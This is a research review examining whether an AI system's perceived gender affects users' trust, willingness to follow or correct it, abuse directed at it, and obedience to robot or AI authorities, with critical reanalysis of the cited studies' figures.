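Goodman (2024), in *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust*, a doctoral dissertation at North Carolina State University, tested medical advice from a voice assistant on 77 younger adults and 73 adults aged 65 or over. The assistant's four voices sounded like a younger man, a younger woman, an older man and an older woman.

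In each case, participants read about a patient's symptoms and saw three possible diagnoses, one calling for emergency treatment, one for an ordinary appointment and one for care at home. The assistant then named one diagnosis and recommended the matching care. Participants rated how likely they would be to follow the recommendation in that situation. After six cases with one voice, they rated their trust in it and moved on to the next voice.

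| Voice | Trust (1 to 5) | Likelihood of following (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Younger male | 3.26 | 5.90 |
| Younger female | 3.17 | 5.68 |
| Older male | 3.16 | 5.66 |
| Older female | 3.22 | 5.76 |

Participants trusted the younger male voice significantly more than the younger female one, but trusted the older female voice slightly more than the older male one. Averaged across the two ages, the male voices scored 5.78 for likelihood of following and the female voices 5.72, a gap of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. All the participants heard all four voices, which made the comparison quite sensitive, so a strong general preference for male voices would probably have shown up. Goodman concluded that the effects of voice were small and gave no consistent evidence of gender bias.

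The dissertation also gives little support to the idea that people prefer a machine of their own gender. An overlap in gender and age between the participant and the voice did not predict trust, but how similar participants felt to the voice did, whatever its gender and age.

Goodman told participants that the assistants were still in development, which gave them some reason for caution, but the results do not separate sound recommendations from unsound ones. That distinction matters for symptom checkers. In a 2015 audit of 23 online checkers, which the dissertation cites, the advice on what level of care to seek was accurate in only 57% of cases, so users who readily followed it would often have been following bad advice.

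In *Gendered anthropomorphism in human–robot interaction*, Zhu, Su and Zheng (2025) found that participants were more willing to take on difficult work with help from a feminine-coded robot than from a masculine-coded one. They asked 169 Chinese students to imagine being a technician at a company that had one month to do a checking job that normally takes several. The technician could refuse without penalty or accept for a bonus, and would have help from a very humanlike robot called either Erica or Eric. Average willingness was 6.31 out of 9 with Erica and 5.41 with Eric.

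In a second study, students worked on 20 hard visual puzzles while one of the same robots suggested answers. Before they started, their willingness averaged 6.83 with Erica and 6.09 with Eric. Afterwards, they rated Erica more trustworthy (6.77 against 5.97) but not significantly more capable (6.20 against 6.02).

Zhu and colleagues argue that trust explains the greater willingness, but the students stated their willingness before working with the robot and rated their trust only at the end. A more serious weakness is that each robot was used in only one classroom per study, so any existing difference between the two classes would look like an effect of the robot's gender. The reported group sizes in the second study also add up to 160, although the stated total is 130.

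Being willing to start a task with a robot's help is also different from following its advice. The results don't show how often the students took the robot's suggestions or whether the suggestions were right.

### What people decide

The most direct test of status characteristics theory is *Humans vs. AI or Women vs. AI?*, presented at the American Sociological Association's meeting in August 2026. In the first of two experiments, participants made decisions with a partner presented as a man, a woman, a male AI or a female AI. Participants accepted less influence from women than from men, as the theory predicts, but accepted as much from the female AI as from the male AI and from men. The second experiment compared two types of task and again found no gender gap for AI on either.

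This null result is more informative than most because the same procedure detected a bias against women when the partners were human, which suggests it was sensitive enough to detect gender bias. The second experiment also counts against task fit, at least when people have to make a decision instead of giving a rating.

The researchers interpret their result to mean that AI stands outside the usual status hierarchies. A less sweeping explanation is that people already expect an AI to be good at the task, so gender changes their expectations less. In the earlier example with invented values, masculine coding adds 0.2 to expectations and feminine coding subtracts 0.2, which makes the gap between a man and a woman 0.4. If being an AI adds 0.7, the combined expectation is 1 − (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.76 for the masculine-coded AI and 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 for the feminine-coded one, so the gap shrinks to 0.26.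 With q at 0.2, as before, the difference in how often users keep their own answer falls from 8 percentage points to about 5, and an experiment that could detect the larger difference might miss the smaller one.

Other research conflicts with this, including *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025), though judging a boss is different from accepting a partner's advice. The findings on task fit and on decisions can be reconciled more easily. Someone rating an assistant's credibility may have little to go on except the impression it makes, while someone making a decision can also weigh what it recommends, and so may give the voice less weight. On present evidence, task fit affects how credible a feminine-coded assistant seems, but neither task fit nor a general masculine advantage reliably affects whether people follow the advice.

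Even if studies proved that people follow masculine-sounding machines more, that would not show how people respond when the machine is wrong. The closest evidence comes from Wijenayake and colleagues' quiz, but its peers were presented as human, and the 2026 experiments suggest that such effects may not carry over to AI.

Suppose an assistant is right 90 times in 100, and a feminine voice makes users reject an extra 10% of its answers on contracts without looking at them more closely. For every 100 answers, users would on average catch one more wrong answer and reject nine more right ones.

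## Are feminine-coded assistants interrupted, exploited and abused more, and does that mean they are corrected more?

The limited evidence suggests that people make more sexual remarks to feminine-coded assistants than to masculine-coded ones. In one economic game, people also took advantage of partners labelled female more often than partners labelled male. There is no good evidence that people interrupt feminine voices more. None of this research shows that people catch more of a feminine-coded assistant's mistakes, or that users who show an assistant less respect check it more.

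### Interrupting a smart speaker

Mahmood and Huang (2023), in *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, studied what people do when a voice assistant makes a mistake. They told participants that the device being tested was a prototype smart speaker, but it was an ordinary loudspeaker with a ring of lights. An experimenter behind a partition chose its replies by clicking buttons.

Each participant completed six shopping tasks, each with a different assistant and a list of five items. The assistants had names that suggest no gender, such as Galaxy and Mist, and spoke in a feminine, masculine or ambiguous voice. In every task, the assistant confused one item with something that sounds the same, such as "flour" with "flower". It named the item it had found and asked whether to add it to the cart. If the participant objected, it got the item right on the second attempt. It then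 either apologised and explained the confusion, or offered a $10 credit. Participants who missed the error could still notice it when the experimenter handed them a printed sheet of their "delivered" items.

The main analysis covers 21 women and 19 men. Men interrupted the assistant during the error in 19.8% of trials (21 of 106) and women in 9.6% (12 of 125). The gender of the voice made no significant difference (p = 0.435).

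The study shows that men interrupted more than women did, whatever the assistant's voice. It does not show that men interrupted feminine assistants more than masculine ones, though it is sometimes misread that way. With only 33 interruptions, or about 11 per voice, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between voices. Mahmood and Huang tested whether men were especially likely to interrupt the feminine voice when it was not making an error and found no sign of this (p = 0.464), but they report no such test for interruptions during errors.

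The ambiguous voice also sounded more masculine than intended. On a scale from 1 (feminine) to 5 (masculine), listeners in a pilot test rated it 3.25 on average, but participants in the main experiment rated it 3.93. The experiment therefore came closer to comparing one feminine voice with two masculine ones.

The voice did affect some other responses. Men smiled, nodded or reacted nonverbally in other ways about twice as often to the feminine voice as to the masculine one (1.08 times per task against 0.53). The gap was wider when the assistant apologised (1.47 against 0.61). Participants also rated the feminine voice slightly more competent than the masculine one (4.00 against 3.83), although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

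Apologies made the assistants seem warmer, while the credit left people more satisfied with how the assistant handled the error. Mahmood and Huang write that the credit also made the assistants seem more competent, but their table shows the reverse, with figures identical to those for warmth. One set is probably a copying mistake, so the competence result is best ignored.

The most interesting figures for oversight are the errors that participants missed, which the researchers recorded but did not set out to study. Men, who interrupted more, also missed more errors. They missed eight and caught 93%, while women missed one and caught 99%. This is weak evidence, because two or three inattentive men could account for all eight misses, and the paper does not break the misses down by voice.

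Mahmood and Huang also excluded two participants who each missed the error in five of their six tasks. That makes sense in a study of apologies, since people who don't notice a mistake can't judge how well the assistant made up for it. But the exclusion removed ten missed errors and left nine in the data.

### Exploiting a partner in a game

*AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025) used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In this version, players earned points worth money. If both cooperated, they got 70 points each, and if both defected, they got 30. A player who defected while the other cooperated got 100.

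The 402 participants, all from the UK, played ten rounds, each with a new partner. In eight of the rounds, a label described the partner as a human or an AI bot, and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. Participants read that each bot had learned by watching people play and was then required to state a gender identity. In fact, software chose every partner's move at random.

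People may defect because they are greedy or because they expect the other player to defect. To separate these motives, Bazazi and colleagues also asked participants to predict what each partner would do.

| | Expects partner to cooperate | Expects partner to defect |
|---|---|---|
| Participant cooperates | Mutual benefit | Unconditional cooperation |
| Participant defects | Exploitation | Distrust |

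With human and AI partners pooled, participants defected in 41.4% of rounds against partners labelled female, and 48.6% of those defections were exploitative, so exploitation made up 0.414 × 0.486 = 20.1% of all choices. Against partners labelled male, they defected in 60.3% of rounds, but only 18.4% of those defections were exploitative, so exploitation made up 0.603 × 0.184 = 11.1% of all choices. The same calculation for all four labels gives the following figures.

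| Per 100 choices (human and AI partners) | Female | Non-binary | No gender | Male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant defects | 41.4 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 60.3 |
| of which exploitation | 20.1 | 22.4 | 18.8 | 11.1 |
| of which distrust | 21.3 | 27.6 | 32.4 | 49.2 |
| Participant expects cooperation | 73.0 | 66.2 | 60.8 | 40.1 |
| Exploitation as a share of those expecting cooperation | 28% | 34% | 31% | 28% |

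Participants treated partners labelled male differently from the other three groups. They exploited partners labelled non-binary at least as often as partners labelled female, and Bazazi and colleagues also found that people treated those three groups much alike.

The last two rows help explain the gap between male and female. By definition, people exploit a partner only when they expect that partner to cooperate. Participants expected cooperation from 73% of partners labelled female but only 40% of those labelled male. When they did expect it, they exploited both at the same rate, about 28%. The label seems to have affected participants' expectations more than their willingness to exploit. The partners' behaviour gave no basis for the difference in expectations, since all of them cooperated about half the time.

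The pattern was similar when the partner was an AI. Participants cooperated with 55.0% of AI partners labelled female, 48.5% of those with no gender, 47.5% of those labelled non-binary and 40.3% of those labelled male. Female was the only label for which people cooperated significantly less with an AI than with a human (55.0% against 62.2%). Exploitation was also more common against female-labelled AI than against any other type of partner, so it made up at least a fifth of the choices in those rounds.

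Live Science's *When an AI algorithm is labeled 'female'* accurately reported that people are more likely to exploit female AI partners than male ones, but participants also cooperated with female-labelled AI more than with any other AI.

Across all the labels, participants exploited AI partners more often than human ones (about 21% of choices versus 15%). Most of this difference came from men, who cooperated with 47.9% of human partners and 42.7% of AI partners. Women cooperated with both about equally.

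Bazazi and colleagues write in their summary that participants distrusted male-labelled AI more than male-labelled humans, but in their results distrust was most common toward the humans.

The design may also have exaggerated the effect of gender. The researchers told participants in advance that they would see each partner's gender, then displayed it throughout the round and changed it between rounds. Someone who uses one assistant every day has much less reason to think about its gender.

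### How common is abuse?

Articles on this subject often repeat that up to half of all exchanges with AI systems are abusive. A count supporting this figure is hard to find. University of Technology Sydney's *Most AI assistants are feminine and it's fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse* (2026) attributes it to a 2025 study, which appeared in the *Journal of Development Policy and Practice* that August, according to Carroll's *Are AI Agents Contributing to Gender Stereotypes?*.

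The description fits *Allusions of Dystopian Technocultures* (Gupta and Chhabria, 2026), which is now assigned to a 2026 journal issue. Its abstract describes an analysis of how AI in sex and care work affects women, and does not mention any count of conversations.

The figure is also older than that article. In *The Ethical Implications of the Chatbot User Experience*, a blog post online by April 2024, Siegel gives a range of 10% to 50%. Siegel credits it to Sheryl Brahnam, a researcher at Missouri State University, but doesn't name a study.

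Brahnam and Antonella De Angeli did measure abuse in *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners*, which analysed conversations with Jabberwacky, a chatbot that won a 2005 prize for humanlike conversation. They found that 10% of the word stems (words without their endings) were abusive, and that about 11% of the sample concerned hard-core sex. The lower end of the range may come from this study. But the 10% is a share of word stems, not conversations, and people who talk to a chatbot for fun may behave differently from people who want it to do something. The 50% figure should not be used until somebody identifies a count that supports it.

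Large totals can mislead too. The University of Technology Sydney article reports that BIA, the chatbot of the Brazilian bank Bradesco, received 95,000 sexually harassing messages in a year. BIA had more than 800 million interactions from 2016 to about 2021, according to Beatrys and Peruzzo. Spread evenly over five years, that is about 160 million a year, so harassing messages would make up about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. This estimate is rough, because the bank may not count messages and interactions the same way and some harassment is hard to detect, but it is far below one in two.

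These totals don't show whether a feminine persona attracts more abuse, because they don't compare it with other personas. In a 2023 experiment cited by the Sydney article, sex was the focus of 18% of interactions with a female-embodied agent, 10% with a male-embodied one and 2% with a robot that had no gender. On these figures, humanlike characters of either gender attract sexual remarks, but feminine ones attract nearly twice as many. Siegel reports that Brahnam similarly found that users direct more sexual and profane comments at female-presenting chatbots.

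*ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) collected abusive messages that people had sent to three real systems: a social chatbot, a rule-based chatbot and a task-based system. The messages contained more sexual aggression, directed at the systems' personas, than other commonly used collections of abusive language. This shows that people abuse conversational systems in a distinctive way, but not that a masculine persona would have been treated better.

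### UNESCO's argument and later replies

In 2019 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, published the report *I'd Blush If I Could*. The title was once Siri's reply to "Siri, you're a slut" (Dezeen, *United Nations criticises voice assistants for promoting gender biases*).

UNESCO argued that three design choices reinforce one another. Companies give assistants female voices by default, the assistants obey every command however hostile its tone, and they respond to sexual insults with jokes or thanks. Users may then learn to see women as "docile helpers" and harassment as acceptable. The Next Web (2019) gives examples from the report. When a user called Alexa a slut, it replied, "Well, thanks for the feedback." Google Assistant responded to "You're hot" with a joke about the temperature of its data centres.

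UNESCO's suggestions, as listed in Mobile Magazine's *Female mobile voice assistants*, were that companies should:

- stop making assistants female by default
- explore gender-neutral versions
- improve the replies to gendered insults
- make it easier for users to change assistants
- have assistants announce that they are not human.

Apple had already changed Siri's reply after a 2017 investigation by the news site Quartz, making it "I don't know how to respond to that." It later dropped Siri's female default in English. Such changes may not alter how people perceive assistants. *Designing conversational assistants to reduce gender bias*, from the UK public research funder UKRI, describes a study in which most users still perceived commercial assistants as female, despite companies' stated efforts.

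The Sydney article argues that better design and voluntary guidelines are not enough. It criticises developers for still using stock replies to abuse, such as "Hmm, I'm not sure what you meant by that question". It calls for laws requiring companies to assess and reduce gendered harms, with penalties for those that fail.

The Sydney article describes how users manipulated Luda, a Korean chatbot, into playing an obedient "sex slave", which some people in the Korean online community called a "crime without a victim". UNESCO's concern is what users learn about women, whether or not the software is a victim. Bazazi and colleagues accept that discriminatory attitudes towards an AI may not be a major ethical problem in themselves, but similarly warn that the attitudes could foster harmful habits. Their experiment did not test whether this happens, and the Sydney article also presents it as a risk,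 not an established effect.

If UNESCO is right about the social harm, that is a reason to change how assistants answer abuse, even if abuse does not affect error detection and users catch the same mistakes from every persona.

### Does disrespect lead to correction?

There are two plausible reasons to expect disrespectful users to correct an assistant more. The first is that they may think little of its ability and so overrule it more often. But status characteristics theory implies that they would then reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

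The second is that they are less inhibited about objecting. People in Reeves and Nass's experiment rated a computer more kindly when they filled in the form on that same computer. A user who doesn't mind being rude to Emma would not feel this pull to be polite, and might report a wrong notice period more bluntly. But this helps only with challenge, after the user has found the error.

Disrespect could also make oversight worse, if a manager who snaps at Emma for being slow also neglects to check the summary.

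The evidence on interruptions can't settle whether feminine-coded assistants are corrected more, because an interruption shows only when somebody spoke. In Mahmood and Huang's experiment, participants counted as interrupting during an error if they noticed the error and spoke before the assistant had finished asking "Should I add it to the cart?" Those who waited until the question ended and then said no corrected the error just as well. In ordinary use, people also interrupt because an answer is too long or they have changed their minds.

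Users can insult an assistant without checking its answers. Sending a sexual message to a bank's chatbot, for example, does not involve checking whether it gave the right balance. People also swear at a system because it has made a mistake, and in that case insults and detected errors would rise together. But these users noticed the mistake before they became rude, so the rudeness did not help them find it.

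In the Prisoner's Dilemma, participants had no errors to find. Exploiting a partner even requires a kind of trust, because it earns the most when the partner cooperates. Participants expected partners labelled female to cooperate much more often than they did, and took advantage of some of them on that basis. If users also assume that a feminine-coded assistant has good intentions, they may be less suspicious of its work, although a well-intentioned assistant can still make errors in a contract. It is unknown whether they are less suspicious.

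### What a study would have to measure

To link disrespect to correction, researchers would have to record how people treat an assistant both when it is right and when it is wrong. Suppose Emma and Marcus each read out 100 wrong statements and 100 right ones, with the following invented results.

| | Emma | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions during wrong statements | 30 | 15 |
| Interruptions during right statements | 30 | 5 |
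| Share of interruptions that fall on errors | 50% | 75% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0 | 0.61 |

Users interrupted Emma twice as often as Marcus during errors, but they interrupted Emma just as often when it was right, so their interruptions show no ability to tell when it was wrong. They interrupted Marcus less, but more selectively. Counting only interruptions during errors could therefore make it seem that users supervised Emma more closely.

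Researchers would also need to separately measure the steps between the persona and the correction. They could log whether people opened the source document, ask them privately which statements they thought were wrong, and record whether they then objected aloud and fixed the mistake. Raters who don't know which persona a participant heard could score transcripts for rudeness.

The planted errors would have to be harder to catch than those in the shopping experiment, such as a flower in place of flour. A wrong clause in a long contract would be a better test. The 40 participants in Mahmood and Huang's main analysis caught 231 of 240 errors, or 96%, which left almost no room for a difference between voices.

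The sample would also have to be larger. Suppose users catch 60% of one persona's errors and 70% of the other's. If each person sees one error, a study with the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 353 people per persona. Showing each person several errors would reduce that number, but not proportionally, because people who check carefully for one error tend to check carefully for the others.

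A correlation between rudeness and error detection would not show that one causes the other, because confident or expert users might be both ruder and better at finding mistakes. Researchers could test for causation by randomly asking some participants to be curt with the assistant and others to be polite, and by randomly assigning the persona separately. If curt users found more errors without rejecting more correct statements, and if a feminine voice made people curt when nobody had asked them to be, that would be some evidence that disrespect for a feminine-coded assistant improves oversight.

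## Do people obey a machine that is given authority over them?

Many people obey such a machine, at least for a while. In the best-known experiments, about half of the participants continued a dull task because a small robot urged them to, even though they had said they wanted to stop and knew they could leave. People usually obey a human more than a machine. None of these experiments tested whether a masculine-coded machine is harder to disobey than a feminine-coded one. The researchers who varied an AI manager's gender asked people for their opinions of it but did not measure obedience.

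Obeying an order is different from accepting a decision as fair or thinking a manager is competent. Suppose the company makes Marcus the office manager's supervisor, reversing the usual arrangement in which a person reviews an AI's work. The office manager might redo a report because Marcus told them to, even if they think the order is foolish. They might also think Marcus is highly competent but still object when it gives someone else a bonus.

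### Orders to carry on with a dull task

In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, while an experimenter urged anyone who wanted to stop to continue. *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013), a University of Manitoba study, kept the urging but replaced the shocks with a tedious task. Participants renamed computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes, supposedly to produce examples for a machine-learning system. The researchers told them twice aloud and once in writing that they could leave at any time.

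When participants tried to stop, the experimenter first said, "Please continue. We need more data." If they insisted, the prods became firmer, up to "The experiment requires that you continue." For half the participants, the experimenter was a 27-year-old male actor in a lab coat. For the rest, it was a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a child-like voice. The researchers introduced the robot as an advanced AI, but a person in the next room secretly controlled it.

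In the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), two of the researchers reported that 86% of participants obeyed the man to the end and 46% obeyed the robot. People argued with the robot and proposed compromises, but many then carried on renaming files. Some said afterwards that they had obeyed it even though they thought it might be broken. This is worrying for oversight, because neither suspecting a fault nor objecting stopped these people from obeying.

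Participants may have been obeying a person as well as the robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes the paper as raising the possibility that participants shifted the role of authority from the robot to a person. A university had set up the experiment, and someone there presumably wanted the files.

*Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) extended this work with a series of experiments comparing a human authority with a remote-controlled robot and with robots that had different bodies. About half of the participants continued for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body or of how autonomous it seemed. They tentatively suggested that obedience may depend more on how much authority people think the robot has.

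A later study, *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, found a smaller gap, with 63% of participants obeying a humanoid robot and 75% obeying a human. According to SWPS University in Poland, participants changed an average of 355 files under human supervision and 224 under the robot. They averaged 23 seconds per file with the human and 82 with the robot. At 82 seconds each, 224 files would take more than five hours, so a few very slow people probably raised the robot group's average.

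*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) found that people obeyed a robot as often as a professor in a version of Milgram's shock experiment, with an actor playing the victim. Science in Poland reports that 90% of participants in each group pressed all ten buttons. With 20 people per group, the experiment could have missed a true difference of almost 20 percentage points. Obedience was also so high that there was little room for one authority to be obeyed more than the other.

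### Authority without the power to punish

Airline crew who stay silent often fear punishment or a damaged relationship. Participants faced neither risk with the robot at Manitoba, since they could leave without penalty, so these fears can't explain why nearly half obeyed it. They might have obeyed out of politeness or a sense of obligation to the researchers.

Giving a robot power over rewards may make it less persuasive. In an experiment by Saunderson and a colleague, participants did memory and attention tasks, and a robot tried to persuade them to change their first answers. The robot was more persuasive as a peer than as an authority that controlled rewards and penalties. As an authority, it persuaded only about 25% of men and 45% of women, according to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*. Saunderson suggested that the men may have felt threatened by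 a robot with authority over them, but called this "a bit speculative".

*People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (Schneier, 2016) describes an experiment in which people resisted much less. All the volunteers followed a robot's instructions in a realistic staged emergency, however badly it had performed beforehand. The researchers thought the robot may have become an "authority figure" under time pressure. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

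This is closer to over-reliance than anything in the file-renaming experiments, because the volunteers had seen the robot perform badly. But it doesn't show that status caused the obedience. Someone in a hurry, with no better information, might follow any instruction. Schneier asked whether people would trust the robot more or less than a man in a hazmat suit or a woman in a business suit. We would need a comparison like that to tell whether status was the cause.

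### Does a more humanlike machine get more obedience?

*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) measured how long people would keep practising a hard task for different coaches. Participants searched grainy radar images for hostile vehicles among similar-looking harmless ones, and were supposed to practise until they felt ready for a test. After each image, a coach called Alex announced how many targets they had found.

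The first four times participants asked to move on, the coach told them to keep practising, in increasingly firm words. The fourth time, it said that their performance was sufficient but that it was "absolutely essential" to continue. A fifth request ended the session, and there was no test. Participants had some reason to think the coach was wrong, because after every 25 images the screen showed a made-up score just above the pass mark.

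The first study had 60 civilians and three coaches: a woman, a Nao robot and a modified Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum. The coach was either in the room or on live video, with ten participants for each combination of coach and setting. The second study had 91 cadets from the US Air Force Academy, and all the coaches were in the room. It used a different woman and added Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall. The table gives the average time between a participant's first request to stop and their fifth.

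| Coach | Civilians (minutes) | Cadets (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 21.5 | 27.6 |
| Nao | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| Modified Roomba | 9.8 | 11.4 |
| Baxter | not used | 7.8 |

People continued two to three and a half times as long for a human as for a robot. This fits Aharoni and Fridlund's finding that participants did more to appease an interviewer they thought was human. There were no significant differences between the robots. On a scale of human-likeness from 0 to 100, the Roomba scores less than 1, Baxter 27 and the Nao 46, yet among the robots, the cadets practised longest for the Roomba. Training in a chain of command did not appear to make people continue longer for the robots, since the cadets continued for them about as long as the civilians did.

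Physical presence had a weak effect. Civilians continued for 15.6 minutes with a coach in the room and 11.7 with one on video. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054) until Haring and colleagues adjusted for how long each person had practised before asking to stop (p = 0.047).

People kept practising with the robots for about ten minutes after first asking to stop, but this may overstate the robots' authority. No group practised without a coach, so it is unclear how long people would have continued without one. The advice to keep practising was also sensible, because an earlier study had found that people need several hundred attempts to master the task, and these participants had made about 23 when they first asked to move on.

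The cadets worked more slowly for the Nao than for the woman (18.5 seconds per image compared with 14.1), much as the Polish participants were slower for a robot. But they found the targets just as accurately, so they were not being careless. The cadets who worked for the woman also completed four times as many images, and the extra practice may have made them faster.

Experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni, described in Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025), suggest that seeming human can reduce a machine's influence. In the first, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The more humanlike they rated the AI, the less often they changed their answers. In the second, participants made moral judgements, such as what to do after a restaurant undercharges them. They preferred a humanlike voice agent to a robotic one but followed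 the robotic one more.

Scott-Sharoni's explanation is automation bias, the tendency to see machines as more objective than people. This is plausible, but the trivia result, as described, is a correlation with people's own ratings of the AI. People who had already decided to ignore the AI might have rated it differently as a result, or a third trait might explain both the rating and the decision.

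The other two experiments are weaker evidence about obedience. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, people became less cooperative over time with a humanlike agent but stayed steady with a robotic one. Nobody was giving orders, so this shows retaliation against an uncooperative partner. In a driving simulation, the most realistic of the four experiments, participants did not consistently obey either type of agent. Georgia Tech concludes that "robotic beats relatable" when the goal is safety and compliance. The driving result gives little support for that, since ignoring a warning is equally dangerous whichever agent gives it.

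Haring's and Scott-Sharoni's results are compatible. Haring and colleagues changed the robots' bodies but gave them all the same voice and script, so their experiments would not have detected any effect of a humanlike manner. Neither set of results shows that people use better judgement when they follow a robotic system.

### Commands and suggestions

A machine's phrasing can also make it sound like a superior. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (Nass, Moon and colleagues, 1995), 48 people worked with a computer on a desert survival problem. The dominant version used assertions and commands, expressed high confidence and always went first. The submissive version used questions and suggestions, expressed low confidence and always went second. Both gave the same basic information.

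Participants recognised which computer was dominant, but on average rated the two about equally competent. They rated a computer as more competent when its style matched their own personality, and they were also more satisfied with their own performance. The match accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in competence ratings that other factors in the analysis did not explain (partial eta squared of about 0.21).

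This evidence suggests that one manager would consider Marcus more capable because it gives orders, while another would prefer the same advice as a suggestion. Either could trust Marcus too much for a reason unrelated to the quality of its advice. However, the participants only filled in questionnaires, so the results do not show whether they would follow commands more often than suggestions.

The experiment did not vary the computer's gender, but gender may have affected which participants were classed as dominant. The researchers classed participants as dominant or submissive using a test that Sandra Bem published in 1974 to measure psychological androgyny, the mix of masculine and feminine traits in a person. Some of the "dominant" participants may therefore have been people who described themselves in stereotypically masculine terms.

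### AI managers labelled male or female

*Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* examined how people judge an AI with power over their pay. Cui and Yasseri recruited 556 US adults online and put them in teams of three to identify a robber among five cartoon suspects. They told participants that a manager would choose the best player, who would receive an extra £0.50. They described the manager as either a human or an AI, and labelled it male, female or of unspecified gender. There was no manager, and software chose the winner at random.

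Afterwards, participants rated the manager's trustworthiness, competence and fairness, and their own willingness to work with a similar manager, from 0 to 10. The table shows how far non-winners' ratings fell below those of people who won under a male human manager. The figures allow for participants' earlier views of managers, age, education, and how much they thought they had contributed.

| Manager | Fairness, women | Fairness, men | Competence, women | Competence, men |
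|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male AI | −1.3 | −1.4 | −1.2 | −1.4 |
| Female AI | −3.5 | −2.9 | −2.9 | −2.7 |
| AI, unspecified gender | −3.6 | −2.0 | −2.9 | −2.3 |
| Male human | −1.6 | −1.5 | −1.6 | −1.7 |
| Female human | −2.2 | −2.6 | −1.9 | −2.8 |
| Human, unspecified gender | −2.3 | −0.7 | −2.2 | −1.0 |

Among people who did not win, women rated the female AI about two points lower for fairness than the male AI, and men rated it one and a half points lower, both large differences on a ten-point scale. But women rated the AI of unspecified gender as low as the female one. This suggests that, for women, the male label reduced blame, rather than the female label increasing it.

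The statistical tests are less clear than the table because Cui and Yasseri compared every group with people who had *won* under a male human manager. A significant result for the female AI therefore combines the effect of losing with the effect of gender. If the groups were about equal in size, the fairness gap between the female and male AI would be about 2.8 standard errors among women and 2.3 among men. Chance alone would not often produce gaps that large, though these two managers were picked from six after the results were known.

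Cui and Yasseri also conclude that winners gave male managers more credit. The evidence for this is weak, because winners did not rate the other managers significantly differently from the male human manager.

Participants read that the AI had learned only from groups of one gender and had then been assigned that gender. Some may have been judging the training data, which, unlike a name or voice, could plausibly affect an AI's decisions.

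Losing mattered most to people who thought they had contributed more than their teammates. For each point by which they rated their own contribution above the others', women who did not win rated a human manager 0.75 points less fair and an AI manager 0.44 points less fair. For men who did not win, the drops were 0.38 and 0.44 points. Much of the anger at these managers, whatever their gender, was about missing a reward.

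### Adding a face

The same research group tested the gender effect again with larger samples. Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026), in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, ran two experiments with the same robber puzzle and random award, but every manager was an AI. In the first, 1,157 people read a short description of the manager that referred to the AI as "she", "he" or "the manager" and presented it either as a confident problem-solver or as cautious and inclined to give in.

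The manager's gender did not significantly affect any rating. Winning or losing had the largest effect, with partial eta squared between 0.046 and 0.075. The description of the AI's ability had a much smaller effect, at most 0.014, and mattered mainly to people who lost, who judged the capable-sounding AI less harshly than the hesitant one.

About 777 people in the experiment lost, and among them the manager's gender had almost no relationship with ratings of fairness (p = 0.94). This counts heavily against the earlier finding, because a penalty of 1.5 or 2 points for the female AI should have been obvious in a group that large. The results may differ because participants in this experiment had a description of the manager's ability and so relied less on its gender, as social role theory would predict.

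The second experiment, with 1,348 people, replaced the description with a face. Another 152 people had looked at pairs of blurry variations on one base face and chosen which looked more like, for example, a highly competent woman. Han and colleagues averaged the chosen faces into composites. People disagreed about how feminine or masculine each composite looked, so the researchers sorted the managers by each participant's own impression.

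Participants rated feminine-looking managers as more competent and trustworthy than masculine-looking ones, the reverse of the earlier pattern. Across the whole sample, the effects were very small, with partial eta squared of 0.009 for competence and 0.006 for trust. They were larger among people who won the award (0.020 and 0.021), and neither was significant among people who lost.

The evidence that a manager's perceived gender matters only when the manager delivers good news is weak. The researchers tested directly whether the effect of gender differed between winners and losers, and found no significant interaction. They also write that no result among the losers came close to significance, but their table shows that the effect on competence ratings narrowly missed it (p = 0.056).

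The direction of causation is also uncertain. Participants learned whether they had won before they rated how feminine and masculine the manager looked. If liking the manager made them see a more feminine face, the same association would appear even if femininity had not improved their opinion.

### Is a masculine-coded authority harder to challenge?

None of these studies shows that people obey an authority more when it seems male. At Manitoba, people obeyed a man far more than a robot, but this could be because the robot was a machine, or because it was tiny and child-like. In Haring and colleagues' experiments, both human coaches were women, and people kept working much longer for them than for any robot. The robots all shared one synthetic voice that sounded more female than male. An authority therefore doesn't need a masculine voice to keep people working, but the experiments included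 no male coach, so it is unknown whether one would have done better.

Participants in the manager experiments could not refuse an order or appeal against the award, so there is only a hint that people challenge masculine-coded authority less. Losers in the first experiment found a random decision less unfair when it appeared to come from a male AI. Because the decision was arbitrary, those who doubted the female AI were closer to the truth. But they had no more evidence than the winners, so their doubts probably came more from disappointment than from good judgment. The larger experiment with written descriptions did not replicate this difference. That fits the 2026 experiments on influence, in which a female AI influenced people as much as a male one.

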